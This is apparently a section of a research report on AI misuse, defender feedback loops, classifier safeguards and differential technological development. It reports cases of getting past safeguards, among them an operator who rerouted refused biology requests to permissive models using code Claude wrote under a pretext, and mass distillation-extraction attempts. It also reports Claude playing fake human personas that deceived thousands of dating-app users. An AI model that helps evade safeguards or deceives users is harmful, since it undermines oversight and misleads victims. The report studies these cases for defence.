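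The best example of a lowered skill barrier is a French-speaking activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. Using Claude, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The activist also built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so those customers paid for the AI.

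A group in China that included two undergraduates had AI agents search around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic concludes from such cases that people no longer need to be sophisticated attackers to carry out sophisticated attacks. That may go too far, since one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

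In fraud, the main change is how much labour a small operation can afford. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented characters on the apps and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. A person writing 500 messages a day would need almost 13 years to send that many. The company still hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

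A larger operation does not always do more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and hardly anyone seems to have paid attention. Claude could write the articles, but the agency still had to find readers. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious cyberattacks, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the damage.

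The methods are mostly old. In a separate analysis, Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. Defenders therefore know in principle how to stop many of these attacks, but they have less time to do it and more attackers to deal with. The catalogue also has no entry for an AI that runs an attack from start to finish, which Anthropic considers the most distinctive feature of the highest-risk attackers.

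Other sources support the general picture but don't quantify it. Bengio and colleagues say that security analyses by AI companies show criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations. They find many documented cases of AI being used for scams and fraud, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Puri cites a security company's finding that phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords or money, rose by 1,265% in the year after October 2022. ChatGPT was released during that period, but many other things changed too, and companies that sell protection have a reason to publicise alarming numbers.

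Experiments offer firmer evidence about individual steps. Puri describes research in which Claude 3.5, a 2024 model, wrote phishing emails aimed at particular people that were as persuasive as human experts' emails. This shows that AI can replace a skilled writer of such emails. How much more money criminals steal as a result also depends on banks, email filters and the number of people willing to commit fraud.

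Apart from one case of distillation, every case of misuse in Anthropic's report involved the smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Safeguards may be the reason, as they were for the bird flu researcher. Other possible reasons are that Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, that it costs more to use, and that Anthropic can only report misuse it detects. The report is good evidence that widely available models lower barriers to cybercrime, but we can't tell from it whether each new generation lowers them further, because it doesn't compare attackers who used different generations.

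### Where usage data comes in

None of this evidence separates the effect of usage data from that of other improvements, such as more computing power, because the trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. To test the link to the data loop, researchers would have to run the same uplift trial with the pair of models needed to test premise 2, one trained on usage data and one trained without it.

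Some of the changes clearly have other causes. Puri compared more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He says abilities spread to small models through techniques such as compression and better software around the model. These techniques make misuse easier even if no user conversations are added to the training data.

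Developers also decide which abilities to train. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 matches or beats stronger models on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If so, a company can train on more ordinary data of every kind and still limit some of the abilities that matter most for misuse.

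The effect of usage data on misuse is the effect of data on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on successful misuse. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that capability rises by 0.1% for each 1% more data, and that each 1% gain in capability makes an attacker 2% more likely to succeed. Doubling the usage data would then raise capability by about 7% and the attacker's chance of success by about 15%. These increases are noticeable but small compared with the yearly growth in computing power.

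The two links probably differ between biology and cybersecurity. Few ordinary conversations contain expert laboratory work, and practical biology depends on things that chat logs don't capture. Usage data has improved models more at coding, and the attackers in Anthropic's report relied on agents that could write software, use tools and work through a long task without supervision. A coding agent that learns from usage data to complete more tasks may also become more useful to attackers. If the data loop raises the risk of misuse, the effect is most likely to appear in cyberattacks.

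## What misuse teaches defenders and attackers

Misuse of a hosted model can make later misuse either harder or easier. Like ordinary users, attackers usually leave records, which the developer can use to improve its safeguards. But attackers also learn from their attempts, including the failures, and can pass on what works.

### From banned accounts to new filters

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts and use the findings to strengthen safeguards. Only the last step makes this a feedback loop, because a ban alone removes one user but leaves the model as easy to misuse as before.

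The best-documented cycle concerns cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the threat the attacker posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that someone with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score.

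Anthropic changed what it looks for because of the scores. An attacker's technical skill and range of techniques correlated only weakly with risk, at 0.28 and 0.27. Attackers' actions after breaking in were a better guide. The 54 who used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Anthropic then expanded its classifiers and other detection tools to catch the techniques associated with high scores. It began blocking requests for things like ransomware as they arrive on its most capable models. It also contributed results to Verizon's annual data breach report so that other defenders could use them.

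Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This doesn't show that the new filters failed, because much of the rise came before the changes and better detection may explain part of it. But the paper doesn't report how much misuse the filters prevent, and nobody outside the company can yet see whether they worked.

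Other companies and other kinds of misuse have the same gap. Anthropic recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development after investigating people who had used Claude for weapons work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) claims that every operation the company disrupts helps it refine its defences. Both accounts are believable, but neither includes a measurement.

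### Measured results and false alarms

Anthropic has published better figures for filters it trained on synthetic examples instead of detected misuse. These filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a test on 5,000 real conversations, an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

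Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people attack the earlier design and found two types of attack that got past it. They replaced separate checks on the prompt and the answer with one that reads the two together. To save money, they also used a more expensive check only on conversations that a cheaper one found suspicious.

The final version of the filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme had found such methods for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Here the defenders learned from attacks they had commissioned, so a filter can improve before anyone misuses the model in earnest.

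Even if a filter flags only 0.05% of conversations, most of its alarms are probably false. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter catches it, 49 of the 50 flagged conversations are harmless. At a flag rate of 0.38%, 379 of 380 would be harmless.

Biologists faced many false alarms when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Because misuse could be catastrophic, the company initially blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to the less capable Claude Opus 5. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the filter should catch, consulting experts and retraining the filter on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic checked that the filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but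 it published no figure for how many it misses, so it is hard to say whether the change reduced safety.

### How attackers adapt

Attackers also run experiments. One AI company that wanted to distil Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that new detection methods used to slow attackers down, but that attackers may now be able to get round each one faster than defenders can produce the next.

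Attackers can also learn from safeguards which requests to send to other models. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

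OpenAI described similar behaviour in October 2025, when a probably Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each company may see only part of an operation. That is a good reason for companies to share warnings, as Anthropic did with other laboratories in the virology case.

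A filter's effect on total misuse therefore depends on what people do after it blocks them. Suppose half of all attempted misuse happens on one company's service, and a new filter blocks 90% of the attempts there. If everyone it blocks gives up, total misuse falls by 45%. If 60% of them succeed with another model, total misuse falls by only 18%.

### Gradual release as a way to learn

Releasing a model may make later models safer if developers learn from its misuse, as OpenAI has argued for years. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it was mainly watching for risks such as political disinformation and malware. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it went on to stop hundreds of people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

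OpenAI aimed some of its first safeguards at the wrong problem. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to prevent long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI also built classifiers for hate speech and other harmful content, then used them to clean the data for later models. This is a complete negative feedback loop, because experience with one model changed the training data for later ones.

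Staged release is a slower, more cautious way to release a model. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while studying possible harms with outside researchers. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that such pauses also give society time to strengthen vulnerable systems.

The method works only if the developer keeps control between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access. Meta limited its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and the weights leaked about a week later. Serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years, according to Solaiman, so a leak can end the experiment before it produces results.

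A deeper disagreement is whether lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI is improving in steps, so the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI says it initially withheld GPT-2 because it then expected a sudden leap.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-named author of its 2022 post, accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history. There is some support for his accusation in the record, since OpenAI released GPT-2 cautiously, in stages, and was already studying the effects and learning from them as it went.

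Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that safeguards that work on one model may fail on the next, and that waiting for visible harm means responding too late. The first objection is strongest for abilities that appear suddenly. A developer whose model can't find unknown software flaws, for instance, learns little from it about how people will misuse one that can.

OpenAI accepts that gradual release has limits. If a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company says it may restrict the model to trusted users or test it in a controlled setting. In August 2026, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It therefore expanded testing before any release and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

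A month later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Anthropic has also studied the cyber abilities of its most capable model before offering it to the wider public. Both companies still learn from release, but they now want evidence about the most severe risks beforehand. Seger and colleagues recommended much the same in 2023.

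### Communities that share deepfake models

Developers lose most of this control when they publish a model's weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) looked on two model-sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, for image generators that someone had adapted to produce realistic pictures of a particular real person.

A technique called low-rank adaptation lets people customize an image generator to depict a particular person by training a small add-on, leaving the original model unchanged. Training takes as few as 20 photographs of the person, a powerful home computer and about 15 minutes. Anyone who downloads the add-on can then generate as many pictures of that person as they like.

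By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Users uploaded almost 2,400 such models in December. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled models on both sites by hand and found about 2,000 that depicted real people, 96% of them women. Some of the women were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

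It is harder to tell how many of the models are for sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to hide what a model was for.

Better technology helped. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator that was better and easier to customise. By December, 44.3% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai were designed to depict real people. This supports premise 3, that more capable models make misuse easier.

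Sharing models increases the harm because each upload saves other people the work of making one, and online tutorials teach them to make their own. But Hawkins and colleagues did not test whether people who download these models later upload their own. Only 2,804 users had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Tips seem to have mattered little as an incentive, since they came to about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents a model.

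A data loop would also require people's use of these models to produce data that improves later ones. Hawkins and colleagues report no sign of this. Creators train the models on photographs of the victim, which exist before anyone uses the model. Downloads and comments might help creators decide what to make or fix next, but the study did not measure that. The study is good evidence that harmful models spread, and that they spread faster when a better base model arrives, but it is not good evidence that misuse makes the models more capable.

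The pictures could also end up in later training data through the web, but without careful filtering they would be more likely to degrade the models than improve them.

Model-sharing sites can weaken the amplifying loop. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for realistic pictures of minors. Because so few people make most of the deepfake models, bans could reduce the number of new ones, but they would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

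### Speed, visibility and reach

Defenders can ban an account within hours, but they need longer to retrain a filter. Anthropic spent several weeks on the biology filter for Fable 5, and the cyberattack analysis covered a year of accounts. Attackers can adapt an open-weight image model in minutes. Even withholding code may not help for long. Seger and colleagues report that when Google published a technique for imitating artistic styles without the code, one person reproduced it for Stable Diffusion in 11 days and released it publicly.

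Defenders also see less than attackers do. A hosting site can count downloads, but nobody can count the pictures people make on their own computers. Defenders can't see everything people do with hosted models either. The virologists' platform used a service that did not retain customers' data, which hid the content of their requests. A developer needs records both to improve its models and to investigate misuse, so strong privacy for customers weakens both the data loop and the defenders' loop.

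A new filter on a hosted model applies to every user at once, which gives defenders a large advantage. But the filter has no effect on software that already runs elsewhere. One consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, and the platform ran on local models. Banning the account ended Claude's help with the engineering, but Anthropic could not switch off the platform.

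The defenders' loop is therefore strongest while only hosted models have a dangerous ability. That period can be short, because the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. Lehane expects open models to keep approaching today's frontier and cites his colleague Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited time when defenders can use the best AI to protect important systems before powerful attacks become widespread.

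### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

Learning from misuse works well for spam because there are many cases, each does limited damage, and it is usually clear afterwards what went wrong. If a developer needs a hundred examples to build a good filter, the harm done while collecting them is tolerable. Developers can't rely on this approach for engineered pandemics, because even one would do intolerable harm.

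A long period without a catastrophe is not much reassurance either. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, then the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest yearly risk that n quiet years leave plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After three years without a misuse disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual probability of one is 63%, and after ten years it is still 26%. The real risk may be far lower, but so short a record can't show that it is. New models also change the risk, so experience from earlier years may count for even less.

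Defenders can learn from warning signs before anyone is hurt. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers adversarial. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme. A filter needs clearly labelled examples, and research is harder to label than fraud. A fraud has a victim who lost money, but the same virus experiment might lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist's messages may not show which.

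For rare harms, developers therefore have to rely more on commissioned attacks, limited access and filters that block too much at first. These methods have drawbacks. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude filter instead, so most customers got it sooner, but people with harmless questions about their symptoms or lab results often got answers from a weaker model.

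## What differential technological development recommends

Protection against the worst misuse has to exist before the first attack. Differential technological development is a strategy that aims to influence when technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones or at least improve faster.

### From nanobots to AI

When Bostrom proposed the strategy in 2002, he expected some developers to get round any ban on a profitable technology. A few violations may be tolerable for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because each does little damage, but a single release of self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He therefore wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build nanotechnology weapons, because a technology is very hard to contain once many people have it. In biology, vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors should be developed early, and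 biological weapons as late as possible.

He also listed superintelligence among the technologies to develop early, partly because it could shorten the time between the first dangerous nanobots and a defence against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that a superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Nielsen suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective, and wonders how much such judgements depend on which danger people are worried about.

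Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, to answer the objection that someone will eventually build every possible technology. His reply, as summarized in *Differential technological development*, is that even if every important capability arrives eventually, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also noticed that scientists use the objection against cuts to their funding but almost never against increases, though it should apply to both. National self-interest may explain this. If a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone, a government that considers the harm inevitable may develop it to get the benefit.

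In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom added that if protection cannot come before the weapon, the gap between them should be as short as possible, so that other measures or luck can get society through it. He also acknowledged that changing the order gains time but doesn't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers still have the advantage when both technologies are mature.

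Other writers have extended the idea beyond technology. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis traces the term "differential intellectual progress" to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wanted work on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety to outpace work on AI capability. The post suggests an even broader term, "differential progress", which could include political changes such as the spread of democracy, if they reduce risk. It also notes that slowing a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives would count as differential progress, but could still be a mistake because the lost benefits could outweigh the reduction in risk.

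The best-known recent version comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He published *My techno-optimism* in late 2023 in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He calls his approach "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. Looking back a year later, Buterin (2025) described two tests for deciding what to speed up. A technology should improve people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to do harm, and it should spread power instead of concentrating it in a small elite. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines and growing interest in indoor air quality.

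Buterin's second test can conflict with Bostrom's original list, which included surveillance because it makes rules easier to enforce. A centrally run camera network might catch someone building a weapon, but it would also concentrate power. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. So people who agree that protection should come first can still disagree about what to build.

### When changing the timing can work

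Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into guidance for people who fund and regulate research. Their summary of the paper divides risk-reducing technologies into three groups:

- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology. An example is the electronic locks that the US began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- **Defensive technologies** leave it unchanged but reduce the harm, as vaccines do.
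- **Substitute technologies** provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does compared with fossil fuels.

In AI, refusal training and filters are safety technologies. Software patches are a defensive technology, and a substitute technology might be a model that never learned dangerous biology but still does most of what customers want. These differences matter once a model's weights are public, because people who download the model can remove its refusal training, but a patched computer stays patched whichever model the attacker uses.

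Safety technologies also tend to fail when they come late. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on his paper with Sandbrink and others, Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks on nuclear weapons and was slow to adopt them. Officers may even have set the codes to all zeros.

Sandbrink and colleagues say that for the approach to be useful, people must be able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. The published version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps these conditions but renames the approach. In an earlier version (2022), they also say that changing the timing can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

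Foresight can fail badly. In the 1960s, the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used his book to help design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe the effects. People could foresee, for example, that better language models would enable new kinds of scam. But AI abilities that appear suddenly are harder to plan for.

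The second condition is easier to meet for a technology that gets cheaper as people make more of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Governments and researchers kept supporting solar power while it was too expensive to compete, which helped it get through the early doublings. Sandberg expects similar efforts to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and there is already a basic design to improve. He is less optimistic about general-purpose technologies because their effects are indirect and hard to predict. That is a problem for any plan that treats AI as simply dangerous or protective, since it is much harder to tell whether the next general model reduces risk than whether a tool for screening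 DNA orders does.

### Four policies

Calls to put protection first often combine four policies that act on different links in the argument for caution.

Speeding up protection addresses premise 5, that safeguards and other defences grow too slowly. *Preparing for Launch*, from the US policy institute IFP, argues that too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defence more than offence. One willing funder can start such a project without everyone else's agreement. This approach may also meet less resistance than restrictions would, since researchers usually welcome new money and oppose limits on their work.

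Sandberg explains the difference with the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful project goes ahead because one well-meaning group misjudges it. If 20 groups decide independently and each has a 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The same arithmetic helps a good project. Even if each of 20 funders has only a 5% chance of seeing its value, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pay for it.

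Efforts to slow dangerous capabilities target premise 2 and the other causes of progress, such as computing power and AI's help with research. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A narrower policy would let general progress continue and slow only the most dangerous skills, for example by leaving them out of training.

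Restricting access targets premise 3, that more capable models make misuse easier. The model is just as capable, but fewer of the people likely to misuse it can use its dangerous abilities. The restriction does little to weaken the data loop if ordinary customers can still use a version with strong safeguards.

Delaying a model's release interrupts the processes described in premises 1 and 4. It also prevents rivals from distilling the model and temporarily keeps it from criminals, but the research loop continues inside the company.

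A company can combine these policies. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both. This also gives the company a commercial reason to finish the protections sooner.

### Giving defenders better AI

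A 2025 proposal called "differential access" combines restricted access with faster protection in cybersecurity. When deciding who should get a model with strong hacking skills, developers tend to focus more on how criminals could misuse it than on whether it could help the people who protect hospitals, power grids and widely used software. If a developer refuses access to everyone, attackers may still get similar abilities by downloading an open-weight model, stealing a better one or building their own. Defenders would then face AI-assisted attacks without comparable tools.

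The proposal sets out three levels of access:

- **Promote access**, for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes the model widely available and may also offer early access or funding to defenders who would otherwise not use it.
- **Manage access**, for abilities with more potential for misuse. The developer checks who its customers are, limits what each can do and monitors how they use the model.
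- **Deny by default**, for the most dangerous abilities. Only a few carefully vetted defenders can use the model, and in the extreme case only its developer and governments can.

The developer first assesses what the model can do, including what others might build with it. The developer then chooses a goal, such as fixing flaws in popular open-source software, and looks for defenders who can use the model securely and whose work protects many people. A company whose software runs in thousands of organisations would be a better choice for early access than a small business, because one repair could protect all of those organisations.

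Suppose a new model can find complex flaws in code. Before releasing the model more widely, the developer could give vetted security researchers and the maintainers of open-source software an agent built on it. Under the strictest access restrictions, whoever controls the model could run simulated attacks on defenders' systems and share the results without giving defenders access to the model.

Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it offered Fable to the public and Mythos, with fewer restrictions, to approved organisations. But access alone does not protect anyone, because a hospital that learns about 50 flaws still needs staff to repair them, and many organisations lack the money or expertise. Criminals can also steal an approved customer's account, just as the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's threat report used stolen access keys. Tighter restrictions also reduce the number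 of defenders who benefit.

The proposal is a plan, so it doesn't show how much early access would reduce successful attacks. A useful test would be to count the serious flaws defenders had repaired by the time an open-weight model could find them.

### The exposure window

Timing matters because of the exposure window, the time between a dangerous capability reaching people who would misuse it and an adequate defence being in place. If the capability reaches them in month C and the defence is ready in month D, the window is

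D − C,

or zero if the defence comes first.

Suppose a company's model gains a dangerous capability in month 0, but its safeguards keep criminals from using it. An open-weight copy appears in month 8 and a defence in month 14, so the exposure window is six months. These dates are invented, but they show how different policies affect the result:

| Change | Open copy | Defence | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
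| No change | Month 8 | Month 14 | 6 months |
| Defence arrives 3 months sooner | Month 8 | Month 11 | 3 months |
| Capability and copy arrive 3 months later, and defence work keeps its calendar | Month 11 | Month 14 | 3 months |
| Capability and copy arrive 3 months later, and defence work starts only when the capability exists | Month 11 | Month 17 | 6 months |
| Only the copy arrives 3 months later | Month 11 | Month 14 | 3 months |

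Slowing capability therefore shortens the window only if people use the extra time to prepare. Whether they can prepare depends on the defence. Before any model can help a terrorist, a government can stockpile masks or build a system for detecting outbreaks. But if only a new model or an unusually skilled person can find a software flaw, nobody can repair it until one of them does. Delaying the model then delays the repair too.

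Delaying only the open copy avoids this problem, because defenders can work with the original model while criminals wait for the open one. Differential access relies on the same idea. Protection against distillation could also help, if it slows the developers of open-weight models.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In the example, the buffer runs from month 0 to month 8 and the defence takes 14 months, which leaves an exposure window of six months. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by predicting the capability sooner. If researchers predicted it three months ahead, and defence work started then, the defence would be ready in month 11 and the window would shrink to three months.

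Toner argues for using the buffer because the cost of a given capability falls quickly. The best model at any time may need an enormous computing cluster, but a couple of years later a laptop with a powerful gaming chip can often do the same work. She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Governments would at first have to watch only a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions on an AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective, so Toner favours delaying its spread for a while and using the time to prepare.

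Her suggestions include helping the operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-assisted attacks, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Several of the measures don't involve AI, so society can make progress on them without making models more capable.

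The buffer may now be shorter than her plan requires. When Toner wrote, open models followed the frontier by "months or years", but by December 2026 the best was about three months behind overall. Three months is long enough for a company to repair a known flaw, but not for a country to develop a vaccine and build the factories to produce it. The lag for a particular dangerous skill may be longer, especially if developers of open-weight models leave it out of training. But new techniques could also make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving defenders almost no buffer.

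Toner accepts that her approach might not be enough if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together. She also limits it to people misusing AI, because humanity has often adapted to criminals using new tools but has never lived with machines that are more capable than people and might escape human control.

### What the feedback loops add

The case for protecting people first doesn't depend on a feedback loop, as Bostrom's original proposal shows. In the example, the window is six months whether the capability came from usage data, more chips or a researcher's insight.

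A loop strengthens this case if it makes dangerous capabilities arrive faster and faster. Suppose one team builds defences one at a time, taking 14 months for each, and an open copy follows each new capability after eight months, as before. If four dangerous capabilities arrive 12 months apart, the exposure windows are 6, 8, 10 and 12 months. If the gaps shrink from 12 months to nine and then six, the windows are 6, 8, 13 and 21 months.

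If better preparation cuts the time for each defence to 11 months, every window is three months when capabilities arrive at a steady pace, and the windows are 3, 3, 5 and 10 months when the pace accelerates. Saving three months on each defence shortens the fourth window by nine months in the steady case and 11 months in the accelerating one. The savings accumulate because the team finishes each defence sooner and can start the next one earlier. Delays accumulate in the same way if the team starts late.

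Protection can also have its own positive feedback loop. If a defensive product followed the same price curve as solar panels and the total number made doubled every year, starting two years earlier would make it 36% cheaper at any later date. This might apply to mass-produced goods such as air filters or protective masks, but less to a one-off software repair. Sandberg adds that early technologies can become hard to displace as they attract investment, set standards and gain users. This might help both safety features and unsafe designs that arrive early.

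The strength of this argument depends on which loop is causing the acceleration. If the main cause is AI's help with research, as seems likely, a policy that only reduced user data would do little to keep new dangers from arriving faster. Speeding up defences would help whatever the cause.

However, the argument for putting protection first needs evidence that defences will speed up less than attacks, as premise 5 assumes, and not just evidence of acceleration. If better AI halves the time each stage takes in the original example, the open copy arrives in month 4 and the defence in month 7, so the exposure window shrinks from six months to three. If AI speeds up only the dangerous capability and its spread, the copy arrives in month 4 but the defence still takes until month 14, so the window grows to ten months. To keep the window at six months, the defence would have to be ready by month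 10.

Developments that help offence and defence equally may still favour one side. Bostrom called such developments "neutral" for security, except when responsible countries make them and gain an advantage over their enemies. In Garfinkel's (2019) simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, more investment helped the attacker when investment levels were low and the defender when they were high.

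A simpler calculation shows how this can happen in software. Suppose attackers and defenders search independently, and each side finds a share x of all the flaws. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only those that defenders miss, which are

x × (1 − x)

of the total. When both sides find 10% of the flaws, 9% are open to attack. When both find 50%, the figure rises to 25%, and when both find 90%, it falls back to 9%. Better AI for both sides could therefore make software less secure for some years and more secure later. If so, speeding up defence would matter most during the dangerous middle period. In practice, the decline would be slower than this calculation suggests, since many organisations take a long time to install repairs.

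The data loop and the need for early protection may be strongest in different fields. Usage data probably improves models more at coding than at biology, and defenders can use better coding models to find and repair flaws. Vaccines still need trials and factories, so biological defences may fall further behind. A strong case for preparing early against biological attacks would therefore rest mainly on how long the defences take to develop and produce, and very little on what models learn from their users.

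## Whether safety can be advanced without advancing capability

The case for putting protection first depends on people being able to work on protection without also speeding up the danger. There are three reasons to doubt this. Attackers and defenders may need the same skills, safety work may make models more useful and so attract more customers, and some remedies may depend on the technology they guard against.

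### Skills that serve attackers and defenders

Finding software flaws is the clearest example of a skill that helps both attackers and defenders, because users can either repair the flaws a model finds or exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side will gain more from AI.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that optimism about defence often rests on what the best-equipped companies can do. Google, for example, used AI to find a bug in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, in time to fix it before release. Most organisations are unlike Google, and many are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install security updates late. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security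 updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

Firms that neglect security have often escaped harm until now because skilled attackers are scarce. An attack that takes $5,000 of a hacker's time and brings in $2,000 on average isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack becomes profitable, even though the victim's defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to spend more on security only after an attack has done them serious damage.

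This changes the earlier calculation in which attackers and defenders each find a share x of all flaws. Suppose that only a share r of organisations install the repairs in time. Averaged over all organisations, the share of flaws open to attack is

x × (1 − r × x).

If everyone installs repairs (r = 1), this share rises and then falls as AI improves, but if fewer than half do, it never falls. With r at 0.32, the share is about 10% when both sides find 10% of the flaws, 42% when they find half, and 64% when they find 90%. The UK figure is a rough stand-in for r, since some firms without a two-week policy will still act quickly and some with one won't.

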